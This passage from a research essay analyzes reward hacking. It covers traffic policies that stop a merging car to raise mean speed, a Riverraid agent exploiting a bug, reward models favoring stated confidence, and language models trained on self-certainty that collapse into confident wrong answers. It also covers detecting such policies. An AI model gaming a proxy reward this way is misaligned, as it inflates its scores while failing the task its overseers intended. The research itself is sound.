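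In Gans's example, being able to change the spurious feature separately would help. If the model could give the first output the third one's value of s without making it less acceptable, the reward would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.94. The third output's reward is 0.64, so training would favor the altered first output, and acceptability would approach 0.9 instead of 0.4.

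## What the traffic experiments show about rewarding speed

Anything a driving policy does to raise the average speed also changes the road for everyone else, so it can't pick its traffic the way best-of-n picks from a list of answers. Pan and colleagues' 2022 traffic simulation shows what a policy may do when it is rewarded for speed. It was one of four simulators in a larger experiment, and other researchers have since repeated the main result.

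### Nine proxies in four simulators

Pan and colleagues tested whether more capable agents do more damage when their reward is faulty. They used existing simulators of highway traffic, a city during the COVID-19 pandemic and a patient with type 1 diabetes, along with the Atari game Riverraid. They defined true rewards for these environments and wrote nine faulty proxies, then trained policies on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. Their main measure of capability was the size of the policy's network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

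| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Type of error | Did the true reward fall as policies grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scores speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
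| Pandemic | Counts health too little | Misweighting | No | – |
| Pandemic | Leaves out political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Counts smooth movement too little | Misweighting | No | – |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | – |
| Diabetes | Scores health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for three of the four ontological proxies, one of the four misweighted ones and the only scope proxy. In four of these five cases, it dropped sharply at a particular network size while the proxy reward jumped, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Training only the smaller networks would have given little warning of the drop.

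The proportions are only weak evidence that scoring the wrong thing is generally worse than giving the right things the wrong weights, because there were just nine proxies and Pan and colleagues designed them by hand. A "no" in the table also means only that larger networks did no harm. When the researchers trained an agent for longer on the misweighted Riverraid reward, the true reward rose along with the proxy at first and then fell.

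They also varied capability in two other ways. In traffic, they rounded the policy's chosen accelerations to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. In the pandemic simulator, they increased the share of the population tested for infection, which gave the policy better information. The true reward tended to fall slightly, again with no clear change in the proxy reward. These results count against the view that a proxy fails only when its own value becomes extreme, because the true reward fell while the proxy reward barely changed.

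### Which of these rewards score a correlate

The ontological cases matter most for the question of wrong features, but only one of the four clearly rewards a correlate.

The pandemic proxy scores no wrong features and only leaves out political cost, which is a large omission. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a version in which political cost has a weight of 10 in the true reward, the same as infections. Larger policies learned to impose restrictions early, before intensive care units filled up. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but it meant strict rules when the public could see few signs of illness.

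In Riverraid, the proxy rewards the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward is the game score. Larger policies shot less but flew better and survived much longer, and they earned points by passing checkpoints. Survival is a cause of a high score in this game, and rewarding it worked, except when some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock runs, which let them survive without flying anywhere.

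The diabetes proxy scores the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, while the true reward is the cost of treatment for a patient with little money. Risk is a cause of cost because it leads to emergency visits, which Pan and colleagues price at $1,350 each. Larger policies reduced the risk by giving more insulin, at $0.32 a unit, but the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. Improving the rewarded feature therefore helped one part of the goal, but the way the policies improved it harmed another part.

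*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later reversed the roles in this simulator, making health the goal and rewarding low cost. Under an ordinary treatment program, the health and cost rewards were positively correlated, perhaps because a patient whose blood sugar is under control needs less insulin. A policy trained on the cost reward gave slightly less insulin than the ordinary program, and the patient's typical glucose levels were far outside the healthy range. This version is a much better example of rewarding a correlate than the original, because cheap treatment accompanied good health but did not produce it.

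Traffic is therefore the only one of Pan and colleagues' own ontological cases in which the designer replaces the goal with a feature that merely seems to go with it.

### The car that stops merging

In the merge simulation, cars from an on-ramp try to join a highway. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can and brake when they get too close to the car in front. The policy sets the acceleration of the remaining cars based on their positions and speeds and those of the cars directly ahead and behind. In Liu and colleagues' version, the proxy and the true reward have the same terms for acceleration and for the gaps between cars, with the same weights. The only difference is that the proxy has a term for speed where the true reward has one for commute time.

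Smaller policies merged the car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones stopped the merging car on the ramp. The cars on the highway then didn't have to brake for it, and they greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, so the mean speed rose. The mean commute time also rose, because the stopped car made no progress.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same behavior and noted that the stopped car also blocks the cars behind it. The true reward, which is higher when commutes are shorter, had a median over five training runs of −2,280 for a policy that imitates human driving, −57,380 for one trained only on the proxy, and −930 for one trained directly on the true reward. However, they adjusted their training settings partly to make sure that the proxy would be well optimized and that this kind of failure would occur, so the results show how bad the failure can be but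 not how often an engineer should expect it.

The blocked ramp also appears in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), which uses the same simulators to test a way of correcting such rewards.

### Why the two averages come apart

As the earlier example with two cars showed, the average speed of several cars does not determine their average trip time. If n cars each cover a distance d at steady speeds v₁ to vₙ, the mean trip time is

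(d/n) · (1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/vₙ),

which depends on the average of the reciprocals of the speeds, not on the average of the speeds themselves.

Suppose 11 cars each have to travel one kilometer. If they all drive at 15 meters per second, the mean speed is 15 and the mean time is 66.7 seconds. Now suppose one car stops on the ramp, and the other ten speed up to 20 meters per second and finish in 50 seconds. The stopped car is counted as taking 300 seconds, the full length of the run.

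| | Mean speed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 cars drive at 15 m/s | 15 m/s | 66.7 s |
| Ten drive at 20 m/s and one stands still | 18.2 m/s | 72.7 s |

The mean speed has gone up by about a fifth, and the average trip has become 6 seconds longer. The mean speed would be 18.2 meters per second however long the run lasted, but the mean trip time depends on the run's length. If the run ended after 200 seconds, the mean trip time would be 63.6 seconds, and stopping the car would seem to have helped. If it lasted 600 seconds, the mean trip time would be 100 seconds.

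Raising a car's speed from 20 to 21 meters per second saves it about 2.4 seconds over the kilometer, while raising it from 2 to 3 saves 167 seconds. Both changes raise the mean speed by the same amount, so a policy trained on mean speed gets no more reward for helping a car that is barely moving than for helping one that is already going fast, and there are many more fast cars to help. When all the cars move at similar speeds, an extra meter per second saves each of them about the same amount of time, so the problem doesn't show up in smooth traffic.

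One could therefore call Pan and colleagues' leading example of an ontological error a misweighting, because commute time puts most of the weight on the slowest cars, while mean speed weights every car equally. A different kind of average would have avoided the problem in this example. The harmonic mean of the speeds over the whole trip, which is the distance divided by the mean time, falls from 15 to 13.75 meters per second when the car stops.

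### When faster traffic carries fewer cars

A city might instead care about throughput, the number of cars that pass a point on the road each hour. Throughput equals speed times density (the number of cars per kilometer). Drivers slow down as the road fills up, so higher density lowers speed.

The engineer Bruce Greenshields proposed the simplest model of this in the 1930s. In his model, speed falls in a straight line as density rises. Suppose cars travel at 100 kilometers an hour on an empty road and stop at 100 cars per kilometer. At a speed of v, the density is then 100 − v, so the flow is v(100 − v) cars an hour.

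| Speed | Density | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 70 cars per km | 2,100 cars an hour |
| 50 km/h | 50 cars per km | 2,500 cars an hour |
| 90 km/h | 10 cars per km | 900 cars an hour |

An engineer who has studied only rush-hour traffic, at speeds below 50, will find that faster traffic always carries more cars. Above 50 the relationship reverses. This is an extremal failure, and it doesn't depend on anyone having intervened, because the same curve applies whether a policy thinned out the traffic or it thinned out by itself.

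In this model, the only way to raise the speed from 50 to 90 kilometers per hour is to keep cars off the highway until the density falls from 50 cars per kilometer to 10. Drivers then travel faster once they are on the highway, but if 2,500 cars an hour still arrive, the queue at the entrance grows by 1,600 cars every hour. A driver who joins the queue at the end of the first hour will wait about an hour and three quarters.

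The flow calculation describes a second way for a speed reward to fail. This failure closely resembles the blocked on-ramp, but it doesn't explain Pan and colleagues' result. Their true reward scored commute time, not flow, and in the example with 11 cars the averages diverge without any limit on how many cars the road can carry. A policy that blocks a busy ramp could fail in both ways.

### The correlation a designer would have seen

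To check whether speed was a poor proxy from the start, Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs each of a policy from the very beginning of training and the policy that reached the highest proxy reward. The correlations were mostly strong and positive. They were lower after training but still high, and policies often exploited the proxy anyway. The only negative correlation was in the merge simulation with speed as the proxy, which also showed the most severe exploitation.

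Laidlaw and colleagues found the opposite correlation, with higher speeds accompanying shorter commutes. The two results may not conflict, because Pan and colleagues compared whole runs of policies in training, while Laidlaw and colleagues compared individual moments of driving that imitates humans. A correlation between speed and commute time describes how they vary under a particular way of driving, and a different way of driving can reverse it.

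An engineer who rewards speed is presumably thinking of ordinary traffic, where higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so checking the correlation there would only have reinforced the mistake. Checking it on the agent's own runs might have revealed the problem, but that would require measuring commute time, and an engineer who could do that would have little reason to reward speed.

Describing the goal in more detail may not help much either. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked a language model, Gemini 3, to write rewards for highway driving, pandemic restrictions and insulin treatment. They compared each reward's ranking of 500 simulated runs with the true reward's ranking. An extremely detailed description of the true reward often produced no better agreement than no description at all. So a designer can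 know the goal quite precisely and still end up with a formula that ranks outcomes wrongly.

### How far each view can claim the merge case

There is a good case for the causal view. When human drivers average 18.2 meters per second, they are probably all driving at about that speed, and a kilometer takes them 55 seconds. When the policy produces the same average by stopping one car in 11, the mean time is 72.7 seconds. The same mean speed therefore goes with a different commute when the policy brings it about than when it is only observed. The failure disappears if we look only at cases where nobody raised the speed on purpose, which is Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart.

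But stopping the merging car does shorten the trips of the drivers on the highway, whereas deleting "perhaps" from an answer doesn't make the answer more correct. Stopping the car improves most parts of the goal and ruins one, so the purely causal case, in which the goal is unaffected, describes this policy poorly.

Laidlaw and colleagues describe the failure in extremal terms. Human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, so the policy has reached a situation where the old correlation no longer holds. This fits Krakovna and Kumar's broad sense of "extremal", which covers behavior that the reward was not designed for. It doesn't fit the narrower sense, because 18.2 meters per second is not an extreme speed, although the distribution of speeds across the cars is unusual.

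Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies among 23 for the merge case, seven of them bad, by comparing each policy's choices with those of a small, trusted policy in the same situations. Detectors based on the average difference between the two policies' choices ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one only 53 to 55 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A detector based on the range of the differences did so 71 percent of the time. On average, the choices of a bad policy did not stand out much, even though they resulted in a blocked ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues' diabetes policy shows how this can happen. It gave slightly smaller doses of insulin, which added up to glucose levels that ordinary treatment rarely produces.

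Liu and colleagues estimated how much time policies spend in situations that a reference policy never reaches. Some traffic policies spent time in such situations even though their training penalized them for straying from the reference. The researchers found no policies doing this in the pandemic and diabetes simulators, but they caution that the network they used for the estimate may have missed rare events. The extremal description may therefore suit the traffic case better than the other two.

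Noise explains very little here, because the mean speed and the mean commute both come from the movements of the same cars, and no random error separates them. Majka and El-Mhamdi's result for jointly normal errors allows the goal to fall steadily if it and the proxy are negatively correlated, as Pan and colleagues found they were here. But the result doesn't explain why they are negatively correlated.

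The view that failure depends on how the feature relates to the goal explains the most about these results. A car's speed is a constituent of its trip time, but the average speed of all cars is not a constituent of their average trip time. This is why higher average speed went with shorter average trip time in smooth traffic, and why a single stopped car was enough to break that link. An engineer could have worked this out on paper before training anything.

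The reward doesn't explain why only the larger networks stopped the car, because it was the same for every network and favored stopping from the start. The smaller networks merged because they had not found, or could not represent, the higher-scoring behavior, and commutes were better as a result.

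## What happens when language models are rewarded for confidence

An answer can be confident in two senses. Its wording can sound sure, for example because it omits "perhaps" or ends with "Confidence: 9". Or the model that wrote it may have given nearly all the probability to a single next word at each step. An answer can be confident in the second sense but not the first, since a model can give nearly all the probability to the word "perhaps".

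Rewards for confident wording mostly arise by accident, when a reward model learns to score such wording highly. Developers deliberately reward certainty about the next word, however, because a program can calculate it from the model's own probabilities. This lets them train on questions whose answers nobody has checked.

### Confidence in the wording

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models prefer answers that state high confidence. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models in which people have labeled one answer in each pair as better. They then added a random confidence rating to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low.

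The most informative comparison used two copies of the same answer that differed only in their confidence rating. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high rating, even when the answer was the worse of its original pair. When the better answer had a low rating and the worse answer a high one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without ratings.

The ratings were random and the answers were identical, so only the stated confidence could have changed the score. The experiment shows that a language model could earn more reward by sounding more confident without improving its answers, but it doesn't show that training leads a model to do so.

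Leng and colleagues compared language models before and after training on human preferences. They asked the models to answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread out before training and bunched near the top afterwards. In their own training runs, stated confidence became a worse guide to correctness, although accuracy generally rose. The prompts in those standard runs did not ask for a rating, so the reward model's bias toward high ratings probably had little direct effect. Training may instead have encouraged a firmer tone in general, which carried over to the ratings.

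Rewarding a wrong feature did only limited harm here, presumably because the reward models also rewarded many features that do improve answers. The findings cover open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters from 2024 or earlier, and newer reward models may behave differently.

### Certainty about the next word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At step t, it gives every token v in its vocabulary V a probability pₜ(v), and then draws the next token, yₜ, from this distribution. Several rewards use these probabilities, averaging one of the following over all the tokens of an answer:

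- Self-certainty: −(1/|V|) Σ log(|V| · pₜ(v)), summed over all tokens v. This is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's distribution. It is 0 when every token is equally likely.
- Token entropy: Σ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v), which is the entropy with its sign reversed, so a surer model earns more.
- Trajectory entropy: log pₜ(yₜ), the log-probability of the token that the model actually wrote.
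- Probability disparity: the gap between the probabilities of the most likely token and the next most likely.

A majority-vote reward is based on final answers instead. The model answers the same question N times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise.

Self-certainty and entropy behave differently once a model is already sure. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens:

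| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.9997, 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 5.52 | 0.003 |

A model with the probabilities in the last row would write almost the same text as one with the probabilities in the row above, but its self-certainty would be more than twice as high. Self-certainty can grow without limit as unlikely tokens become even less likely, whereas entropy can't fall below zero.

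None of these rewards measures whether an answer is correct. Like confident wording, certainty and agreement only correlate with correctness, because they tend to result from knowing how to solve the problem.

### Rewarding certainty in programming

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems. The model normally reasons at length before it writes a program. In separate runs, they rewarded it for passing tests or for one of the four kinds of certainty. They left out majority vote because correct programs can look very different, which makes votes hard to count. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 problems. The main runs had no penalty for moving away from the original model.

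They measured accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems:

| Reward | Highest accuracy | Accuracy late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | 15.4% (step 100) | 15.4% (step 100) |
| Self-certainty | 15.2% (about step 50) | 9.3% (step 200) |
| Token entropy | 16.6% (about step 30) | 13.9% (step 160) |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.1% (about step 50) | 13.9% (step 170) |
| Probability disparity | 15.0% (about step 40) | 13.3% (step 150) |

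At their best, the certainty rewards did about as well as the tests, but all four then lost accuracy. Meanwhile, the model's certainty increased and its answers changed:

| | Near the start | Tests, step 100 | Certainty rewards, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 24.5 | 30.6 to 36.2 |
| Length in tokens | About 7,300 | About 5,300 | 731 to 1,049 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 11.4 | 4.2 to 5.3 |
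| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.017 to 0.030 |

In an appendix, Jin and colleagues report that with 16 answers per problem, training on any of the three certainty rewards other than self-certainty ended with answers of about 8,000 tokens, close to the maximum length. They don't explain how this fits with the short answers at step 100. The answers may have shrunk first and later filled up with repetition. With 8 or 12 answers per problem, the same three rewards led to short answers. In both the long and the short answers, the model had become almost certain of each token it wrote.

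Jin and colleagues then checked whether certainty still distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones. They drew eight answers per problem from the models at step 105 and calculated a rank correlation, which compares every correct answer with every incorrect one. If the correct answer is more certain in 80 percent of these pairs and less certain in 20 percent, the correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If certainty is unrelated to correctness, the correlation is 0.

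The correlation between certainty and correctness was higher after training on tests than after training on self-certainty, for every measure of certainty used. Training on self-certainty made the model more certain of both its correct and incorrect answers, so their certainty scores overlapped more. The other certainty rewards had the same effect. However, the comparison did not include the original model, so part of the difference may come from training on tests, which could have strengthened the correlation.

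Some of the damage was hard to undo. When Jin and colleagues switched the reward from self-certainty to tests at step 50 and trained for 40 more steps, the model reached 15.1 percent, but it reached only 12.0 percent when they switched at step 105. Models trained on token entropy recovered better, reaching 14.8 percent after a switch at step 105.

It is also unclear how much of the early performance came from rewarding certainty. In another set of runs that allowed longer answers, a model trained with random rewards reached 15.2 percent, compared with 14.5 percent for the best certainty reward and 18.5 percent for rewards based on tests. The model may therefore have learned nothing from the certainty reward about which programs are correct.

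### The same pattern in mathematics

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found a similar rise and fall when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, a majority-vote reward worked as well as rewarding correct answers. Later, the model's answers to each problem increasingly agreed with one another while its accuracy fell. Using five different rewards, they varied the batch size, sampling temperature, KL penalty and number of answers per problem. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable one collapsed after around 1,000 steps.

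They explain the early gains as sharpening, meaning that training makes a model's existing preferences stronger. If the majority answer to a problem has probability p, the ideal update for a KL penalty of strength β changes it to

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40 percent rises to about 64, 83 and 93 percent over three such updates. Each actual training step produces only part of this increase. An ideal penalized policy applies the same reweighting formula to any reward, and the formula works the same way whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

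Sharpening alone can't explain the collapse. The theorem assumes that the majority answer to each problem never changes. Suppose a model's majority answer is right on 60 out of 100 problems, while a single answer is right half the time. Sharpening would raise accuracy from 50 to 60 percent and leave it there. But He and colleagues define collapse as the point where the majority-vote reward matches the true reward less than 1 percent of the time, and all seven models in one of their comparisons reached it. Unless almost all of a model's majority answers were wrong to begin with, some of the correct ones must have become wrong.

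This can happen because all the problems share one network. When He and colleagues instead trained on 25 problems one at a time, using trajectory entropy, the model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred.

How long a model trains before collapsing depends heavily on its earlier training. With a majority-vote reward, almost none of the rewards given to the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B were correct by step 200. More than 80 percent were still correct for a model of the same size that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning. Across the seven models, those that took longer to collapse also tended to gain more from training on correct answers. He et al. therefore suggest using a short majority-vote run to predict how well a model will respond to ordinary reinforcement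 learning.

The form of the reward affects how the answers deteriorate. One of the rewards was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of about 0.35 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003, so this reward strongly favors short answers. Averaging over tokens removes that bias but rewards padding. A 100-token answer with an average log-probability of −0.5 can raise it to about −0.13 by adding 300 repeated tokens with a log-probability of −0.01 each. He et al. observed short answers under the product reward and repetition under the two entropy rewards.

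The most extreme results come from *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (October 2026). Lu, Yang and colleagues rewarded a version of Qwen3-1.7B for self-certainty on 7,420 mathematics problems. Between steps 30 and 80, its self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while its accuracy fell from 73.43 percent to zero. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also fell to zero.

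In one example, the model's answer got worse during training while its certainty rose. The problem is to find the sum of the proper divisors of 284, and then the sum of the proper divisors of the result. The first sum is 1 + 2 + 4 + 71 + 142 = 220, and the proper divisors of 220 add up to 284. At step 20, the model solved the problem in 2,691 tokens. At the end of training, it used 3,641 tokens and repeatedly checked its list of divisors, but left out 142 even though it had already calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142. Its average self-certainty on the problem had risen from 93.74 to 101.60.

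Changing how strongly the reward favored confident answers did not prevent the decline. Lu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to the two most confident of eight answers and 0 to the rest. Accuracy peaked at 75.89 percent but ended at 6.14 percent.

### Whether self-certainty is a stable reward

He and colleagues list self-certainty and majority vote as the rewards that degrade most slowly. Self-certainty looks much worse in other experiments. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared it with majority vote and true rewards on several Qwen and Llama models, using 1,024 training problems per run.

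| Experiment | Models and problems | Accuracy under self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, mathematics | Declined slowly, with no collapse in one pass through the data |
| Jin and colleagues | 1.5B model, programming | Fell furthest of the four certainty rewards |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, programming | Reached 41.5%, against 34.6% with tests |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen and Llama models, several subjects | Collapsed in every setting |
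| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | Fell to zero |

Part of the disagreement is about how long to train. He and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each reward and saw slow degradation during one pass through the data, and they don't claim that self-certainty stays safe indefinitely. But Lu and colleagues saw accuracy reach zero within a single pass through a smaller set of problems, so longer training can't be the whole explanation. Differences in settings probably matter too, since He and colleagues found that batch size and the number of answers per problem strongly affect when a model collapses.

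The Qwen3-4B result is the best evidence for rewarding self-certainty. This reward's advantage over the test-based reward appeared early and lasted until the run ended at step 105. On a newer set of programming problems, however, the two rewards produced nearly equal scores, 26.3 and 26.5 percent. Greater size alone does not seem to explain the success, because a 7-billion-parameter programming model declined much like the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

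Rahman and colleagues found that a majority-vote reward helped only models with extra mathematical training. Other models failed to improve or improved only temporarily. Before applying reinforcement learning to a Llama model, they then trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by worked-out reasoning. This model improved substantially under a majority-vote reward. Training it on final solutions without the reasoning did not have the same effect.

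These results support He and colleagues' view that the starting model matters, but a model that does well with one reward may not do well with another. The same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model remained stable under majority vote in their mathematics runs but declined under all four certainty rewards in Jin and colleagues' programming runs.

### When these rewards keep working

Training on small sets of problems is safer. He et al. trained the same model on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Accuracy stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but not with 512 or more. The smaller sets also changed the model less, as measured by KL divergence. In another run, they trained and tested a model on the same 40 competition problems, and its accuracy rose and did not fall back.

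Results were worse in programming. When Jin and colleagues trained directly on 279 test problems, accuracy declined more slowly, but with self-certainty as the reward it still fell from 16 to 10 percent.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became more certain of these wrong answers, yet it improved on other problems. So the gains can't have come from certainty being correlated with correctness on the training problems.

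Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step sums the changes computed from many problems and applies the total to a single network. They found that a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong label therefore barely affects its own problem, and matters mainly if the errors from many problems push the network in the same direction.

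Suppose every problem contributes a push of length 1. If 100 pushes point the same way, they add up to 100, but if their directions are unrelated, they add up to only about 10. With 10,000 pushes, the totals are 10,000 and about 100. So as the batch grows from 100 problems to 10,000, unrelated errors fall from about a tenth of the useful signal to about a hundredth.

Wilson and colleagues measured this by comparing the expected update under each reward with the expected update under verified answers. A cosine of 1 means that both point in the same direction, and a negative one means that they point partly in opposite directions. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base at the start of training, they estimated:

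| Reward | Cosine with the verified update |
|---|---|
| Verified, with about 20% of labels flipped at random | 1.01 |
| Verified, with about 20% flipped according to answer length | 0.29 |
| Majority vote | 1.00 |
| A learned reward model | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty | 0.90 |
| Answer length | −0.42 |

The value of 1.01 is due to sampling error. Random flips and length-based flips introduced the same number of wrong labels, but only the length-based ones changed the direction much, because they favored the same kind of answer on every problem. Majority vote's errors are specific to each problem, so they mostly cancel out.

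The value of 0.90 for self-certainty helps explain why it can work at first. Its early updates point mostly in the right direction. But the rest of each update favors confident answers on every problem, and a larger batch will not cancel it.

Wilson and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a majority-vote reward. The model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 difficult problems that were not in its training data. By step 20, it was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

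The match with verified rewards holds for individual updates, but not for whole training runs. At step 20, the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 had risen from 74.7 percent to 77.2 percent with majority-vote training and to 84.5 percent with verified training. The runs were also too short to cover the later collapse that He and colleagues observed. Rahman and colleagues describe a model trained on science questions that improved for a while, then after about 500 steps moved toward giving a single output, which maximizes agreement. Once a model favors the same output on every problem, its errors are no longer specific to each problem and stop canceling out.

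A certainty reward can also be made harder to exploit. Lu and colleagues ranked the tokens in each answer by certainty and compared answers at ten levels of the ranking, from most to least certain. One answer beat another if it was more certain on at least eight levels, so a few extremely certain passages could not make up for uncertainty elsewhere. An answer earned a reward only if it beat at least three quarters of its competitors, and answers shorter than 550 tokens did not count.

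With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy over 12 sets of problems rose from 39.18 to 45.29 percent by the end of training. The reward still contained no information about correctness, so rewarding a correlate does not have to cause a collapse within a run of this length. Excluding short answers was not enough by itself, since in a separate comparison a length limit alone gave a final accuracy of 65.2 percent, against 72.7 percent for the full method.

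### What kind of failure this is

The causal view predicts that rewarding certainty will weaken its link to correctness, because a model can become more certain either by learning to solve problems or by writing text that is easier to predict. Lu and colleagues note that self-certainty has shown promise for choosing among a fixed model's answers. If high certainty indicates correctness when someone only selects answers, but stops doing so when training raises it, the failure passes Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart.

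However, Lu and colleagues also construct an example in which accuracy collapses although training only reweights answers that the model already gives. The model begins each answer with one of three tokens, and only one of them leads to a correct answer. The most certain answers are wrong but initially rare. Let θ measure how far training has favored certainty:

| θ | Wrong, least certain | Correct, fairly certain | Wrong, most certain |
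|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| 2.19 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| 6 | Under 1% | 4% | 95% |

Accuracy first rises because correct answers replace the least certain wrong ones, and then falls because the most certain wrong answers replace the correct ones. During the fall, certainty rises for both correct and incorrect answers, because the model's certainty about its first token increases and counts toward every answer's score. Jin and colleagues' finding that certainty rose for both kinds of answer therefore fits a causal failure well but doesn't rule out selection. To tell the two apart, one could draw a very large number of answers from the original model and check whether the most certain few are usually wrong.

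The shorter answers point toward a causal explanation. A model may well be right when it gives short, confident answers to easy problems. If training teaches it to answer hard problems the same way, it loses the reasoning those problems need. This would resemble the earlier case of easy and hard prompts, except that here answering confidently also makes the answer worse.

It would also explain why accuracy falls, when a purely causal failure would leave it flat. Solving a hard problem often involves trying an approach, noticing a mistake and changing direction, and a model can hardly be certain of every token while doing this. He and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal that training on certainty suppresses the uncertain transitional words that support reasoning. They object that the proposal does not predict when such training will help, because base models that started with more uncertainty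 did worse in their experiments. It may still explain how the damage happens once training has gone too far.

Models can also lose this reasoning without writing shorter answers. The model in the divisor example wrote more than before, but much of the extra text repeated checks without correcting the mistake. In Jin and colleagues' runs, answers that reached the maximum length were also highly predictable, though they were less harmful than the short ones. In the runs with 12 answers per problem, final accuracy was 13.3 to 13.9 percent for the maximum-length answers and 12.5 to 12.9 percent for the short ones.

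Independent noise can't explain the most severe results, because at worst it returns the goal to its starting level. Lu and colleagues' Qwen model solved about 68 percent of 500 problems from the same test before training, so an accuracy of zero is far below where it started.

Extremal Goodhart is harder to rule out, because certainty rose well above its original range as accuracy fell. If this were the main cause, keeping the model closer to its starting point should help. Jin and colleagues found that a small KL penalty slowed the decline and left final accuracy slightly higher for trajectory entropy and probability disparity. But the penalty did not stop the decline for any of the four rewards, and accuracy in Lu and colleagues' runs fell to zero with a penalty of the same strength.

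## Whether removing the wrong feature works better than limiting optimization

The causal and extremal views recommend different remedies, so we should be able to test the views by trying the remedies. If a reward for confident wording fails because a model can change its wording without learning anything, the remedy is to stop the wording from affecting the reward, and training less would only postpone the loss. If the reward fails because training leads the model to unusual outputs, keeping the model near familiar outputs or collecting new judgments of the unusual ones should help.

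Removing a wrong feature can also fix an extremal failure, so a successful removal doesn't by itself show that the failure was causal. In Gans's example with three outputs, a spurious feature did harm under pure selection, and a reward without that feature would have ranked the outputs correctly. Whether the removal also discards something useful may be better evidence of the cause. A reward that ignores length gives up something useful if longer answers really are better up to some length, but a model trained on that reward loses nothing if length itself never improved an answer.

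### Splitting a reward model's representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* presents CausalRM, a reward model meant to ignore features such as length without anyone having to name them. An ordinary reward model turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the reward from all of them. CausalRM works as follows:

1. An encoder converts h into two shorter lists, a "causal" one with 128 numbers and a "non-causal" one with 512.
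2. The reward is a weighted sum of the causal numbers alone, and training adjusts it so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones.
3. A second predictor, the adversary, tries to guess from the non-causal numbers which response people preferred. Training improves its guesses but reverses the sign of the correction that reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make these numbers useless for guessing.
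4. A decoder tries to rebuild h from both lists, which discourages the encoder from simply throwing information away.
5. A penalty on each list limits how much information it can carry.

The experimenters compared CausalRM with a standard reward model and two earlier methods. GoalRM trains the representation to separate preferred from rejected responses more sharply, and InfoRM limits how much information the representation holds but does not split it into parts. All figures in the table are percentages, and "new" means problem sets or dialogues from outside the training data.

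| | Standard | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
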